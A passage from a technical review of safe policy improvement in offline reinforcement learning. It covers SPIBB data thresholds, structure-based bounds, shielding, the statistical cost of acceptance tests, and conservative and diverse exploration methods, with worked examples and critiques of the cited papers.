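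In practice, it is hard to keep a neural network strictly inside the permitted range, so the algorithm uses a penalty modelled on PPO's, which removes the incentive to leave the range but does not prevent it. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, the algorithm matched or exceeded PPO and a version of PPO that also learns a world model, and its world model predicted the next state more accurately. A variant that trained its policy entirely on trajectories imagined by the world model learned something in several games but had a lower median score than the other methods.

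The Atari scores measure how well the programs play after training. They don't show how often a single update made the policy worse, which someone deciding whether to deploy an update needs to know. The 100,000 repetitions on a small grid are still more informative for that decision than the 57 games.

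## Using known structure to reduce the data needed

The term 2^|S| in SPIBB's threshold allows for an action that could lead to any combination of states, but in the 25-square gridworld a move can end on at most four squares. An engineer who knows this can replace 2²⁵ with 2⁴. In the simpler guarantee, where every state-action pair is common, this reduces the logarithm from 25.6 to 11.1 and the required visits to each pair from 8.2 million to 3.5 million.

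### Breaking each action into yes-or-no questions

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, shrink the same term without knowing where any action can lead. Suppose an action has 100 records and led to state 1 in 40 of them, state 2 in 30, state 3 in 20 and state 4 in 10. The same information can take the form of a chain of questions with two possible answers each:

| Question | Records | Share answered "yes" |
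|---|---|---|
| Did the action lead to state 1? | 100 | 40% |
| If not, did it lead to state 2? | 60 | 50% |
| If not, did it lead to state 3? | 30 | 67% |

Multiplying along the chain gives back the original frequencies. For state 4, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.33 is about 0.1. In the model, each question after the first becomes an extra state with a single available action, no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its performance. Wienhöft and colleagues call the result a *two-successor* model. They use it only to prove the bound, so nobody has to build it and SPIBB itself runs as before.

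With two possible answers per question, 2^|S| becomes 2², or 4. The price is a larger number of states, at most |S|²|A| in total. Putting both changes into SPIBB's threshold gives

N∧ = [32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] × ln(8|S|²|A|² / δ).

The number of states now appears only as a square inside a logarithm. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the original logarithm is about 705, of which 693 comes from 2^|S|. The new logarithm is about 22, so the threshold is 33 times lower. With 25 states, the logarithm falls only from about 26 to 14. The new formula is worse than the old one only if 2^|S| is less than 4|S||A|, which with four actions means six states or fewer.

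Wienhöft and colleagues say the data saving is a factor of 10 for around a hundred states, but their formulas give a factor of about 5 at that size and reach 10 at about 250 states.

One step of the proof also seems incomplete. It applies the two-answer limit to the first question about each action, but sets no separate limit on errors in the later questions, which have fewer records (60 and 30 in the example). For an action that leads to 1,000 states with equal probability, the errors in the estimated probabilities add up, on average, to nearly four times the limit in the formula. The theorem may still be true, because errors on many next states partly cancel out in the expected return. But someone who needs a strict guarantee should have that step checked first.

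### A tighter bound from the beta distribution

When a question has only two answers, its records resemble tosses of a biased coin, and there are sharper tools for coins than the general inequality behind SPIBB. Wienhöft and colleagues start from a uniform prior, which treats every value of the unknown probability p as equally plausible. After k₁ "yes" and k₂ "no" answers, the updated beliefs about p follow a beta distribution with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1. The error limit is the width of the interval that contains p with the required probability. This interval is widest when the answers split evenly, so for n records its width is at most

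1 − 2 I⁻¹(n/2 + 1, n/2 + 1).

Here I⁻¹, the *inverse incomplete beta function*, is the value below which the beta distribution with those parameters has probability δ/(2|S|²|A|²). The margin ζ is this width times 4V/(1 − γ), minus the estimated gain. The threshold has no direct formula, so a computer searches for the smallest n that makes the margin small enough.

With four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, returns of at most 1, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the three methods require these numbers of visits per pair, before any allowance for the estimated gain:

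| States | Original SPIBB | Two-successor bound | Inverse beta bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.8 million | 18.3 million | 13.3 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 27.7 million | 22.5 million |

Unlike the other two columns, the third depends on a prior. Its 95% describes what someone who began with uniform beliefs should now believe, rather than how often the procedure fails over many repetitions. The two hardly differ with millions of records, but they can with ten or twenty.

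These formulas need careful copying because two of them appear in print in different forms. The theorem for the beta bound omits the 2 in front of I⁻¹, though the paper's summary table includes it. Without the 2, the margin in the example above could never fall below 40 minus the estimated gain, however many records there were. A 2025 paper restates the two-successor threshold with ζ in place of ζ², which would give 1.8 million visits for the gridworld instead of 18.3 million.

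### What the lower thresholds did in experiments

Wienhöft and colleagues accept that their thresholds are still infeasible. Even with 100 states, a margin of 0.1 at 90% confidence requires more than 10 million visits to each state-action pair. In their experiments, they therefore start with an ordinary SPIBB threshold chosen by hand. They calculate the margin it implies, find the two lower thresholds that give the same margin under the new bounds, and run SPIBB with all three.

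They did this 1,000 times for each data size on three problems. The first was the gridworld from Laroche and colleagues. In the second, Wet Chicken, a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. In the third, Resource Gathering, which has 376 states, a program collects gold and gems among enemies. On all three, the lower thresholds produced near-optimal policies from less data. In the gridworld, the beta version needed about half as many records as ordinary SPIBB to start improving on the baseline. Learning that relied on the model everywhere again fell well below the baseline in its worst runs.

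These results are real but provide little evidence about the new theory. In the gridworld, the two-successor formula lowers the threshold from 20 to about 11, a value anyone could have chosen without the formula. Neither threshold is high enough to guarantee anything, and the experiments mainly confirm the earlier finding that thresholds this low can be reasonably safe.

### Environments described by features

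Larger savings require knowledge of the environment. In a *factored* environment, several features describe the state, and the next value of each feature depends on only a few of the others. For example, if a robot's state consists of ten yes-or-no features, such as whether its battery is low or a door is open, there are 1,024 possible states. If the next value of each feature depends on just three features, the model needs only 10 × 8 = 80 probabilities for any one action. With 10,000 records of that action spread evenly across the states, each state has about 10 records, while each combination of values for three features has 1,250.

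*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, by Simão and Spaan, builds this idea into SPIBB. Their bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the factored description instead of the number of states. In their experiments, the factored version needed up to about ten times less data to improve the policy.

The saving depends on the list of dependencies being correct. Suppose a robot's wheels slip on 10% of moves on a dry floor and 50% on a wet one, but the engineer has not listed the floor's wetness as a feature that affects slipping. If 90% of the records come from dry floors, the model estimates a slip rate of 14% everywhere. More records only narrow the confidence interval around 14%, so the new policy will drive across wet floors as if the slip rate there were 14% instead of 50%. The failure probability δ does not account for this mistake,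 because it only limits the chance of being misled by unrepresentative records.

An engineer may not know the dependencies at all. *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) treats the need for this prior knowledge as a practical obstacle and gives two algorithms that infer the structure from the records. It proves that both are safe and compares them with an algorithm that is given the true structure. Inferring the structure avoids errors the engineer might make in specifying it, but the records must then be sufficient to estimate the structure as well as the probabilities.

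### Pooling the records of similar actions

A person may also know that certain probabilities are equal without knowing what they are. For example, a robot may be equally likely to slip in every part of a building, or the same component may fail at the same rate in many situations. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) presents a version of SPIBB that counts such cases together.

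The user labels each possible transition with an expression such as p or 1 − p. If two state-action pairs have the same set of labels, the algorithm pools their records, estimates one set of probabilities for both and compares the combined count with the threshold. In the gridworld example, a move goes in the intended direction with probability p and in each of the other three directions with probability (1 − p)/3. All 100 state-action pairs share this p, so reaching a threshold of 200 takes 200 steps in total. Ordinary SPIBB needs 200 for each pair, or at least 20,000.

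If two actions share the label p for one outcome but differ in their other labels, the algorithm does not pool their records, even though both sets contain information about p. This wastes some data but avoids having to reconcile conflicting estimates.

The user can check the assumption where records are plentiful, for example by comparing how often the robot slips in two busy corridors. But pooling matters most for rare pairs, and two records are too few to tell whether a pair's true slip rate is 10% or 50%. For those pairs, the user has to justify the assumption some other way, such as from the physics of the floor.

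### Removing actions that cannot be best

SPIBB copies the baseline wherever records are few, including the baseline's mistakes. Engelen and colleagues remove some of these mistakes before looking at any data. Using only the rewards and the list of possible transitions, they calculate the highest return a policy can secure from each state if every chance event goes against it, and the highest return if every chance event goes its way. If an action's best possible return is lower than the return guaranteed by acting differently, no optimal policy takes that action, whatever the transition probabilities are.

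In an example from the paper, the program can secure a return of 0 from its present state. Another action loses 1 or 5 points and leads to states where the best possible return is −191 or −195. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best possible return from that action is about −182, so the algorithm deletes the action.

This test is cautious and misses some bad actions. If one action reaches a good state with probability p and another with probability p², the first is better for every p between 0 and 1. But either action could succeed or fail, so comparing their best and worst outcomes cannot show that the first is better. An SMT solver, a program that works with the expressions directly, can in principle settle such cases.

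In practice this was far too slow. On the gridworld, one solver took six hours to show that a single pair could not be removed, and another had found no answer by the 12-hour limit. At six hours each, checking all 100 pairs in this tiny problem would take 25 days. The solvers ran with default settings and a simple encoding, so changing these might make them faster.

### Two orders of magnitude, and worse bad runs

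Engelen and colleagues tested pooling and the faster form of pruning with 1,024 random seeds on each of five problems, using a threshold of 200:

| Problem | States | Distinct unknown probabilities | Effect on the data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 1 | Pooling cut it more than a hundredfold |
| Rock-paper-scissors, 20 rounds | 1,321 | 9 | Pooling cut it more than a hundredfold |
| Resource Gathering | 376 | 1 | Pooling reduced it |
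| Pac-Man | 498 | None labelled | Pruning cut it about a hundredfold |
| Taxi | 501 | 300 | Pruning cut it about a hundredfold, and adding pooling cut it further |

These gains are far larger than those from the two-successor bound, but they depend on the problem. Pruning removed nothing in Gridworld, Resource Gathering or rock-paper-scissors, and pooling cannot help in Pac-Man. The hundredfold gain in Gridworld is roughly what to expect when 100 pairs share a single probability, and few real environments are that uniform.

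In Taxi, Resource Gathering and rock-paper-scissors, some seeds produced a policy that performed worse than the baseline, and the losses were more severe with pooling than with ordinary SPIBB. With pooling, one unlucky estimate affects many state-action pairs at once. In Resource Gathering, for example, enemies attack on 10% of the moves into their squares. Roughly 1% of samples of 200 such moves will contain ten attacks or fewer, and every route past an enemy then looks at most half as dangerous as it is. With separate estimates, some squares would look too safe and others too dangerous, and the errors would partly cancel out.

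Engelen and colleagues write that their version is guaranteed to perform at least as well as ordinary SPIBB. This is true of the guarantee, since pooling does not increase the permitted margin, but in their worst runs the policies themselves performed worse. They tried to fix this by raising the threshold. In rock-paper-scissors, raising it from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the losses and kept the gain in data efficiency, which makes sense because pooled counts reach 1,000 quickly.

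They also point out that every observed loss was within the theorem's permitted margin. At 95% confidence and a threshold of 200, that margin was about 2,895 in Taxi. In the standard version of this game, each step gives a reward of −1, an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off the passenger gives −10, and a delivery gives 20 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.95, returns lie between −200 and 20. The margin is about 13 times the width of that range, so no policy's loss could have exceeded it.

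In rock-paper-scissors, the simulated opponent picks one option 40% of the time and the other two 30% each, so the best policy gains an average of 0.1 points per round and the worst loses 0.1. Over 20 rounds, the expected returns of any two policies differ by at most 4 points. The permitted loss was about 41 points with a threshold of 200 and 19 with a threshold of 1,000, both above that maximum.

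### Keeping away from states known to be unsafe

Because these guarantees concern only average return, a policy may still enter unsafe states as often as the baseline does. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a *shield*, a filter that forbids actions too likely to lead to states known to be unsafe. Earlier shields mostly required the relevant probabilities to be known in advance. This one estimates them from the records, but the user must supply a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and a complete map of which transitions are possible.

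The method has four steps:

1. For each possible transition, compute an interval for its probability from Hoeffding's inequality, so that all the intervals together contain the true values with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability, within those intervals, of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the best choices afterwards.
3. Forbid the action if the corresponding risk of failure is not below a limit θ (theta), such as 20%. Divide the baseline's probability for forbidden actions equally among the permitted ones.
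4. Run SPIBB with this shielded baseline, and never let it restore a forbidden action.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield permits leaves a way to continue with a failure risk of at most θ. A policy's total risk can still exceed θ, because the shield counts only the risk from the current state onward. Suppose θ is 20% and a policy takes five actions in a row that each carry a 10% risk of failure but are otherwise followed by a safe route. The shield permits all five, and the total risk is 41%. The performance guarantee changes too, because SPIBB now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline, which may have a lower return than the original.

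Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions on each of four problems, with SPIBB thresholds of 3 or 7. With small data sets, the shielded versions did better than the unshielded ones on average and, by a wider margin, in the worst 1% of runs. With large data sets, the two mostly performed alike. The benefit was clearest in a simplified Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every data size. On Frozen Lake, where a program crosses slippery ice to a goal, the shielded versions given small data sets learned policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

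Part of this advantage comes from information about which states are dangerous and which transitions exist, which the unshielded methods did not have. Galesloot and colleagues also measure safety indirectly. They take an average return above zero as a sign of safe behaviour, because only unsafe states have a negative reward in these problems. But a policy that usually reaches the goal and sometimes falls into a hole can also have a positive average return.

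The formal guarantee is probably weakest where the gains were largest. With three records of an action on Frozen Lake, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of more than 1, so the intervals exclude almost nothing. In many states, no action can then satisfy the 20% limit, although the theorem assumes that every state has one that does. In those states, the program permits the action closest to the limit and any others nearly as good. With little data, the shield therefore relies mainly on the user's map. It assigns zero probability to any transition missing from the map, even one that appears in the records, so it ignores any way into a hole that the user has overlooked.

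## What caution costs in learning speed

An acceptance test can accept a policy that performs below the floor, or it can keep the baseline when the candidate is better. The failure probability δ limits only the first error. The second is also harder to notice, because a bad policy in use eventually shows up in the results, while nobody sees how a rejected policy would have performed.

### The price of a single test

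The *power* of a test is the probability that it accepts a candidate that beats the floor by a given amount. Suppose the floor equals the baseline's performance, which the user already knows, and the candidate's true performance is 0.02 higher. If the returns have a standard deviation of 0.3, a test based on the normal distribution needs

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / g²

trajectories, where σ is the standard deviation and g the true gain. The lower bound lies z₁ standard errors below the average return, and z₁ is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. For a power of 80%, z₂ is 0.842, because the average falls more than 0.842 standard errors below the true performance only 20% of the time. The formula then gives about 1,390 trajectories.

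If the user has to collect these trajectories after finding the candidate, the baseline earns 0.02 less than the candidate would have on each of them. The total forgone is about 28 units, where one unit is the difference between the worst and the best possible return, such as one patient's recovery. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Trajectories needed | Return forgone while waiting |
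|---|---|---|
| None | 1,390 | 28 |
| True gain of 0.01 | 5,560 | 56 |
| δ of 0.10 | 1,010 | 20 |
| δ of 0.01 | 2,260 | 45 |
| Power of 95% | 2,440 | 49 |
| Floor 0.01 below the baseline | 620 | 12 |
| Standard deviation of 0.6 | 5,560 | 111 |

Halving the gain quadruples the data required, whereas moving δ from 0.05 to 0.01 adds only 62%. Waiting to confirm a small improvement also forgoes more total return than waiting to confirm a large one, even though each trajectory of delay loses less. The last row matters for importance sampling because σ is then the standard deviation of the importance-weighted returns, which is often large.

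There is no delay if the records already exist. Otherwise, the delay depends on how quickly new trajectories arrive. A website with 200,000 visitors a day collects 1,390 trajectories in ten minutes, while a clinic that treats 300 patients a year needs more than four and a half years.

### Weighing the two errors

A bad update can easily lose more than 28 units. A policy that is worse than the baseline by 0.1 per trajectory loses 28 units in 280 trajectories, and 1,000 units if nobody notices for 10,000 trajectories. If an engineer restores the old policy within 100 trajectories, the loss is at most 10 units, which is less than the loss from waiting.

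Seriously bad candidates rarely pass the test. The 5% pass rate applies to a candidate right at the floor. With 1,390 trajectories, a candidate 0.02 below the floor passes about once in 50,000 tests. Among candidates below the floor, the expected loss is largest for those about 0.003 below it, which pass 2% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.00007 per later trajectory. A candidate 0.02 above the floor fails 20% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.004 per later trajectory, about 60 times as much.

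On average return alone, a δ of 0.05 is therefore too strict in this example, unless bad candidates outnumber good ones by about 60 to 1. There are still good reasons to be strict, since an injury may matter more than its effect on the return, and the normal approximation can fail badly when a few large importance weights dominate the average. But the common choice of 5% doesn't come from weighing the two errors, and a user who can estimate the harm from each would do better to calculate δ from those estimates.

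The same reasoning helps in choosing the size of the test. Raising the power from 80% to 95% adds 21 units of waiting. If a failed test is final, the longer wait is worthwhile when the candidate would be useful for more than about 8,000 trajectories from the start of the test.

### Choosing the floor, δ, the margin and the threshold

Lowering the floor saves the most data, but the possible loss lasts as long as the policy does. With a floor 0.01 below the baseline, the user saves about 15 units by waiting less and may lose 1,000 units over the next 100,000 trajectories. If the user resets the floor to 0.01 below the newest policy at each update, ten updates can lose 0.1 in total. Keeping the floor at 0.01 below the original baseline limits the total loss to 0.01.

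Raising the floor increases the data required. If the user demands a gain of at least 0.01, the candidate in the example is only 0.01 above the floor and needs 5,560 trajectories. A candidate whose true gain is exactly 0.01 passes 5% of the time, however much data the user collects. Because tightening δ requires relatively little extra data, a user with a low tolerance for bad updates is usually better off tightening δ before raising the floor.

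Count-based methods such as SPIBB don't change the baseline's probability of taking an action in a given state until that state-action pair has appeared often enough in the data to reach a threshold N∧. Halving the margin ζ quadruples this threshold. Suppose a state occurs in one trajectory out of 50, and the baseline takes a certain action there 5% of the time. That pair appears on average once in 1,000 trajectories, so a threshold of 10 blocks any change for about 10,000 trajectories and a threshold of 50 for about 50,000. A pair that appears in every second trajectory reaches 50 after about 100.

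A threshold therefore causes little delay in common situations, which usually account for most of the return. The delay is longest for actions that the baseline avoids, including any that it avoids by mistake.

How much caution is worthwhile also depends on how often candidates beat the baseline. Suppose each candidate is either 0.02 better or 0.02 worse than the baseline, and the policy the user chooses stays in use until 20,000 trajectories have passed. If half the candidates are better, testing first gains about 150 units on average and immediate deployment gains nothing. If 90% are better, testing first gains about 270 units and immediate deployment gains 320. The average gains are equal when about 80% of candidates are better.

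Good candidates become rarer as the baseline gets stronger. This fits the results of Laroche and colleagues. Their cautious methods fell behind ordinary learning with the weakest baseline but were the only safe ones with the strongest. Strong baselines also leave only small gains. Proving a gain of 0.005 takes about 22,000 trajectories in the example, so someone with a well-tuned system may have to choose between waiting a long time and permitting a small loss.

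### Many small steps: conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration (2002) avoids the risk of a large policy change by making very small ones. A learning algorithm proposes a policy π′, and the update mixes a small share α of it into the current policy π. Thomas and colleagues later used the same formula to limit overfitting, but they chose α by cross-validation, while Kakade and Langford derived it from a theorem.

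The *advantage* of an action is the change in expected return if the program takes that action once and follows π at all other times. Let A be the average advantage of the actions that π′ would choose in the states that π visits, with later visits counting for less. Let ε be the largest size, positive or negative, that this average takes in any single state. A slightly simplified version of the theorem is then

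ρ(new policy) − ρ(π) ≥ αA / (1 − γ) − 2γεα² / (1 − γ)².

The first term is the gain if the program keeps visiting the same states as before. The second allows for new actions that lead to unfamiliar states, where π′ may choose badly. This harm requires two departures from π in one trajectory, one to reach the unfamiliar state and one to act badly there, so α is squared. If A is positive, a small enough α therefore always improves the policy. The best choice is α = A(1 − γ)/(4γε), which guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8γε).

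These steps can be tiny. With γ = 0.95, A = 0.005 and ε = 0.1, switching completely to π′ appears to gain 0.1. The theorem permits only a 0.07% share of π′ and guarantees a gain of 0.00003. At that rate, guaranteeing a total gain of 0.02 would take about 600 updates, even if A never shrank. The true gains may be larger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The user also has to estimate A accurately enough to know that it is positive. If each trajectory supplies one sampled advantage between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 960,000 trajectories for a single update to estimate A to within 0.0025 at 95% confidence.

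This helps explain why conservative policy iteration proved impractical as a safeguard on a toy problem. In the gridworld that Thomas and colleagues used, it needed more than the 1,400 trajectories shown in their plots to change the policy once. Each change requires two batches of trajectories. Kakade's thesis gives the size of one batch only in "big-O" notation, which describes how a number grows but leaves out the constant that multiplies it, so a user can't calculate how many trajectories to collect.

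Trust-region methods, such as the 2015 algorithm TRPO and its successor PPO, are also based on the principle that estimated advantages are reliable only near the current policy. Instead of using the mixture, they limit how much the action probabilities change in one update. TRPO's theory has a bound of the same form, an estimated gain minus a penalty for distance, but applying that penalty would again allow only very small steps. The practical algorithms therefore use looser limits set by hand and estimate advantages without a confidence bound. They learn much faster but have no guarantee for any particular update, so they are better suited to proposing candidate policies than to approving them.

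### Exploring on a budget

A user who can tolerate limited losses can let the program try unproven actions on a budget before the evidence is in. *Conservative bandits*, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016, do this for repeated single decisions by adding a running requirement. With high probability, the expected rewards of the chosen actions must satisfy

total after t rounds ≥ (1 − b) × μ₀ × t, for every t,

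where μ₀ is the baseline action's expected reward and b is the share of it that the user is willing to risk.

Before trying another action, the algorithm checks whether the total would still meet the requirement if every uncertain reward were at its lower confidence bound. If not, it takes the baseline action, which adds to the budget. Suppose μ₀ is 0.40, b is 5%, and an untried action might earn nothing. After 1,000 rounds of the baseline, the algorithm can try that action 52 times, or about once for every 19 baseline rounds. With b at 10%, it can try it once for every nine. As results come in and the lower bound rises, each further trial uses less of the budget.

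*Regret* is the expected reward lost compared with always taking the best action. For K actions over T rounds, the regret of a good unconstrained algorithm grows roughly as √(KT) in the worst case. The budget adds a term of roughly K/(bμ₀) times a logarithm. Wu and colleagues prove that extra regret of about this order is unavoidable.

With ten actions and the numbers above, K/(bμ₀) is 500. Over a million rounds, √(KT) is about 3,200, so the budget adds a modest amount. Over 5,000 rounds, √(KT) is about 220, so the loss from caution is larger than the ordinary loss from learning. A budget therefore suits a system that will run for years better than it suits a short campaign.

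In 2020, Garcelon and colleagues extended the idea to sequences of decisions, under the name *conservative exploration*. Their algorithms run a new policy only if a pessimistic estimate of the total reward so far still meets the requirement, and otherwise run the baseline policy. They prove that regret grows at the same rate as without the constraint. In practice, the early phase may be long, because lower bounds for policies that have hardly run are very loose in problems with many states.

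These methods protect the total reward, not each policy or each person. They may deploy a bad policy as long as earlier gains offset its losses. This is reasonable for clicks on a website, but in medicine, a patient whose experimental treatment fails gains nothing from a total that stays above 95% of the baseline.

### Deploying several accepted policies

Better data can also speed up repeated acceptance tests. Importance sampling favours candidates close to the policy that produced the records. If only one policy runs at a time, the next accepted policy therefore tends to resemble it, so the search may stay in one region for a long time.

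Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, deploy every candidate policy that passes a t-test on held-out trajectories, and divide the next trajectories equally among these policies. To get different candidates, they train one on all the search trajectories and the others on random resamples.

Their theory shows that running all the accepted policies, rather than one chosen at random, spreads the variance of the next round's estimates more evenly over the candidates without changing the average. It does not show that learning is faster. When nobody knows which candidates will come next, spreading the variance equally gives the best worst-case result. A candidate far from any one deployed policy then has a better chance of passing.

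The main experiment used a four-by-four gridworld with an added diagonal move and 40 trajectories per round. Averaged over 50 runs, diverse exploration first confirmed an optimal policy after 16 rounds, compared with 22 when only one policy ran at a time, a difference of 240 trajectories. It found an optimal policy in all 50 runs, while the single-policy version found one in 45. Its average return eventually reached 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the single-policy version. Total returns over the whole of learning were 12% higher with diverse exploration in the gridworld, 5% higher in Mountain Car and 3% higher in Acrobot, where a program swings up a two-part pendulum.

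Cohen and colleagues report error rates well below 5%, but their safety standard is looser than the single-candidate test's. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of bad policies among those accepted. If 20 good policies pass, a bad one can also pass without raising the share of bad policies above 5%.

Their floor is also low, because it is itself a lower confidence bound on the average return of the earlier policies. With the 32 test trajectories from one round and a standard deviation of 0.3, the floor would be about 0.09 below that average. This gap is an unstated margin that shrinks as the test set grows. Some of the speed may come from this leniency, but the single-policy version used the same floor, so the floor can't explain the difference between the two versions.

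Diversity helps only if there are several good but different ways to do the task. In a corridor with the goal at one end, for example, all good policies are nearly the same. Cohen and colleagues also expect the advantage to fade as policies approach the optimum, because fewer distinct policies perform that well.

### Changing only the clear cases

Under the formula for n, reducing the variance faster than the gain can also save data. Suppose a candidate changes every patient's treatment, but most of its benefit comes from a fifth of them. A candidate that changes treatment only for that fifth might keep 80% of the gain with 20% of the variance in the measured difference from the baseline. It would need 0.2/0.8², or about 31%, of the data.

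Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, give a method for finding such candidates when each episode is a single choice between two treatments. The policy may also abstain, and an abstention earns the average of the two treatments' outcomes plus a small bonus p. The algorithm has three steps:

1. On half the data, find the policy with the highest estimated performance and all others that are nearly as good.
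2. Turn each of these into a policy that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
3. On the other half, choose the abstaining policy with the highest estimated value, including the bonus.

When nearly equal policies disagree, it suggests that the data can't settle which is better. Sawarni and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall against the best policy that never abstains. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/(pn), apart from a logarithmic factor, whereas ordinary policy learning generally achieves 1/√n. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the bound by a factor of nearly ten instead of about three.

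That comparison counts the bonus as real reward, so it doesn't directly show that deployed policies improve faster. For safe policy improvement, Sawarni and colleagues replace each abstention with the baseline's choice and test the resulting policy on separate records. They try bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, starting with the smallest, and return the first candidate that passes. A larger bonus generally means more abstentions and fewer changes to the baseline.

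The five tests share a δ of 0.05, which leaves 0.01 for each. In the earlier example, that raised the data requirement by 62%. Even with that increase, the limited candidate described above would need about half the data of a single test of the full candidate, so the method can still be the better choice.

Sawarni and colleagues compared abstention with two versions of the 2015 acceptance test and with a simpler method that tests the policy with the highest estimated performance. The synthetic data had five features per person and between 200 and 5,000 records. They varied the amount of noise and the room for improvement over the baseline, with 100 repetitions per setting according to the main text and 500 according to the appendix. With 1,000 or more records, abstention found improvements most often and gained the most, with an error rate of at most 5%. With 500 or fewer, the simpler method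 did better. The treatment effect in these data changed smoothly from strongly negative to strongly positive, so there were many clear cases for abstention to find. A problem with small effects everywhere would be a harder test.

### Reusing the test records with added noise

Setting records aside for the test also slows learning, because the search can't use them. Dividing δ among all the candidates avoids this but makes each test very strict when there are thousands of candidates. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to search and test on the same records, again for single decisions.

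SNPL (safe noisy policy learning) computes a lower bound for each candidate in turn, adds random noise and keeps the candidates that exceed a noisy threshold, up to a maximum number. It then recomputes the bounds for this short list without noise and returns the policy with the highest estimated benefit among those that pass. The noise, an idea from research on data privacy, keeps the choice from depending much on any single record. This limits how much chance patterns in the records can affect the choice, and a slightly smaller δ corrects for the remaining effect.

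In the main experiment, a large technology company wanted to decide which users should receive text messages. User retention could not fall, and message costs could not rise by more than 50%. The experiment had 2,949 candidate policies, about 13,000 test records and an error level of 0.1. The short list held at most ten policies, and reusing the records required an error level of about 0.08 instead of 0.1. Dividing 0.08 among ten candidates instead of 0.1 among 2,949 roughly halves the data needed for the same margin of error.

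Cho and colleagues drew 300 samples of each size from the test records. They compared SNPL with three ways of splitting the data and with dividing δ among all the candidates. With 12,000 records and bounds that hold at any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy 99.3% of the time, and the best alternative did so 34% of the time. With 1,000 records and approximate bounds, SNPL's rate was about 30 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. SNPL made no errors in any of these runs. With 4,000 records and approximate bounds, dividing δ among all the candidates produced a larger average gain than SNPL, because the bounds were tight enough to choose from the full list.

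On synthetic data with a stronger signal, SNPL did much worse:

| Number of candidates | SNPL | δ divided among all candidates | A quarter of the data for search, the rest for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19% | 63% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 54% | 51% |
| 2,500 | 20% | 54% | 51% |

The percentages show how often each method returned a new policy. Cho and colleagues attribute the contrast to having designed SNPL for weak signals and large sets of candidates.

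The amount of noise suggests another explanation. With the published formulas and settings, the noise for 12,000 records is typically about 15 for the threshold and 29 for each candidate, while the lower bounds differ by no more than about 2. If the experiments used these formulas, the short list was close to a random draw from the first few dozen candidates. A random draw would work badly when good candidates are rare, but it would work well for the text messages. The company had used most of its 1.2 million records to build a list of promising policies, so almost any ten would include a good one. If the short list was nearly random, drawing ten candidates at random before looking at the test records, and dividing the full 0.1 among them, should do about as well with a simpler proof.

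### Settling for better instead of best

The wait also depends on the goal of learning. In *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026) compare the data needed to find the optimal policy with the data needed to find an *improving* one, defined as one that beats both treating everyone and treating no one. In their setup, there are k equally common types of people, and the records contain n treated and n untreated people of each type. An algorithm may decline to answer, but both its error rate and its rate of declining must be at most δ.

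Let τ be the smallest treatment effect that the algorithm has to recognise, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between one treated and one untreated person's outcome. Then

n = 8σ² ln(2k/δ) / τ² is enough, and

n = σ² ln(1/(6δ)) / (2τ²) is the least that any algorithm needs in the worst case.

Both formulas apply to both goals, but τ refers to different people in each case. To find the optimal policy, the algorithm has to determine the right treatment for every type, so τ is the smallest effect across all types. Finding an improving policy only requires identifying one type that treatment clearly helps and one that it clearly harms. The policy can then treat the first, leave the second untreated and follow existing practice for everyone else.

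Suppose there are ten types, σ is 0.4, δ is 0.05, and treatment helps some types by 0.1 and harms others by 0.1. Then about 770 records per type and treatment, or 15,000 in total, are enough for either goal. If the effect on one of the types is only 0.01, the improving policy still needs 15,000 records, while the formula for the optimal policy gives 1.5 million. The extra data settles the treatment of one type, which can change average performance by at most 0.001. If the effect on that type is exactly zero, no amount of data can meet the requirement for the optimal policy.

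In the example, the formulas' lower limit is about 10 records per type and treatment, and the upper limit is 80 times higher. Bastani and colleagues describe the two limits as equal up to constants, but only the upper one increases with the number of types. The formulas also measure improvement against treating everyone or no one. A hospital that already chooses treatments case by case has a stronger baseline, and beating it may take more data than the formulas indicate.

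An even easier goal is to find out whether an improving policy exists. A test for this can pool weak evidence from many types, so it may show that treatment helps some of them without showing which. Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which one record per type and treatment is enough to tell whether an improving policy exists, but finding one takes more records as the number of types grows. The proof covers only algorithms that treat the types with the strongest evidence of benefit first. The growth is also slow, at most the sixteenth root of the number of types, or a factor of about 2.4 for a million types. Knowing whether an improving policy exists could still help someone decide whether to pay for more data or keep the current policy.

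## Conditions under which the guarantee fails

The failure probability δ doesn't cover mistaken assumptions, such as when the engineer in the robot example left out the wet floor. A bound can also be wrong because the environment has changed, the log contains mistakes, an unrecorded factor affected the outcomes, or the reward measures the wrong thing. More records of the same kind don't correct these errors and can make a bad candidate policy more likely to pass.

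### A changing environment

Suppose a candidate policy would have beaten the baseline by 0.06 two years ago, but its advantage has shrunk steadily and it would now do 0.02 worse. Its average advantage over the two years is 0.02. A test that pools all the records treats them as samples from a single environment, so with enough records it will almost certainly accept the candidate.

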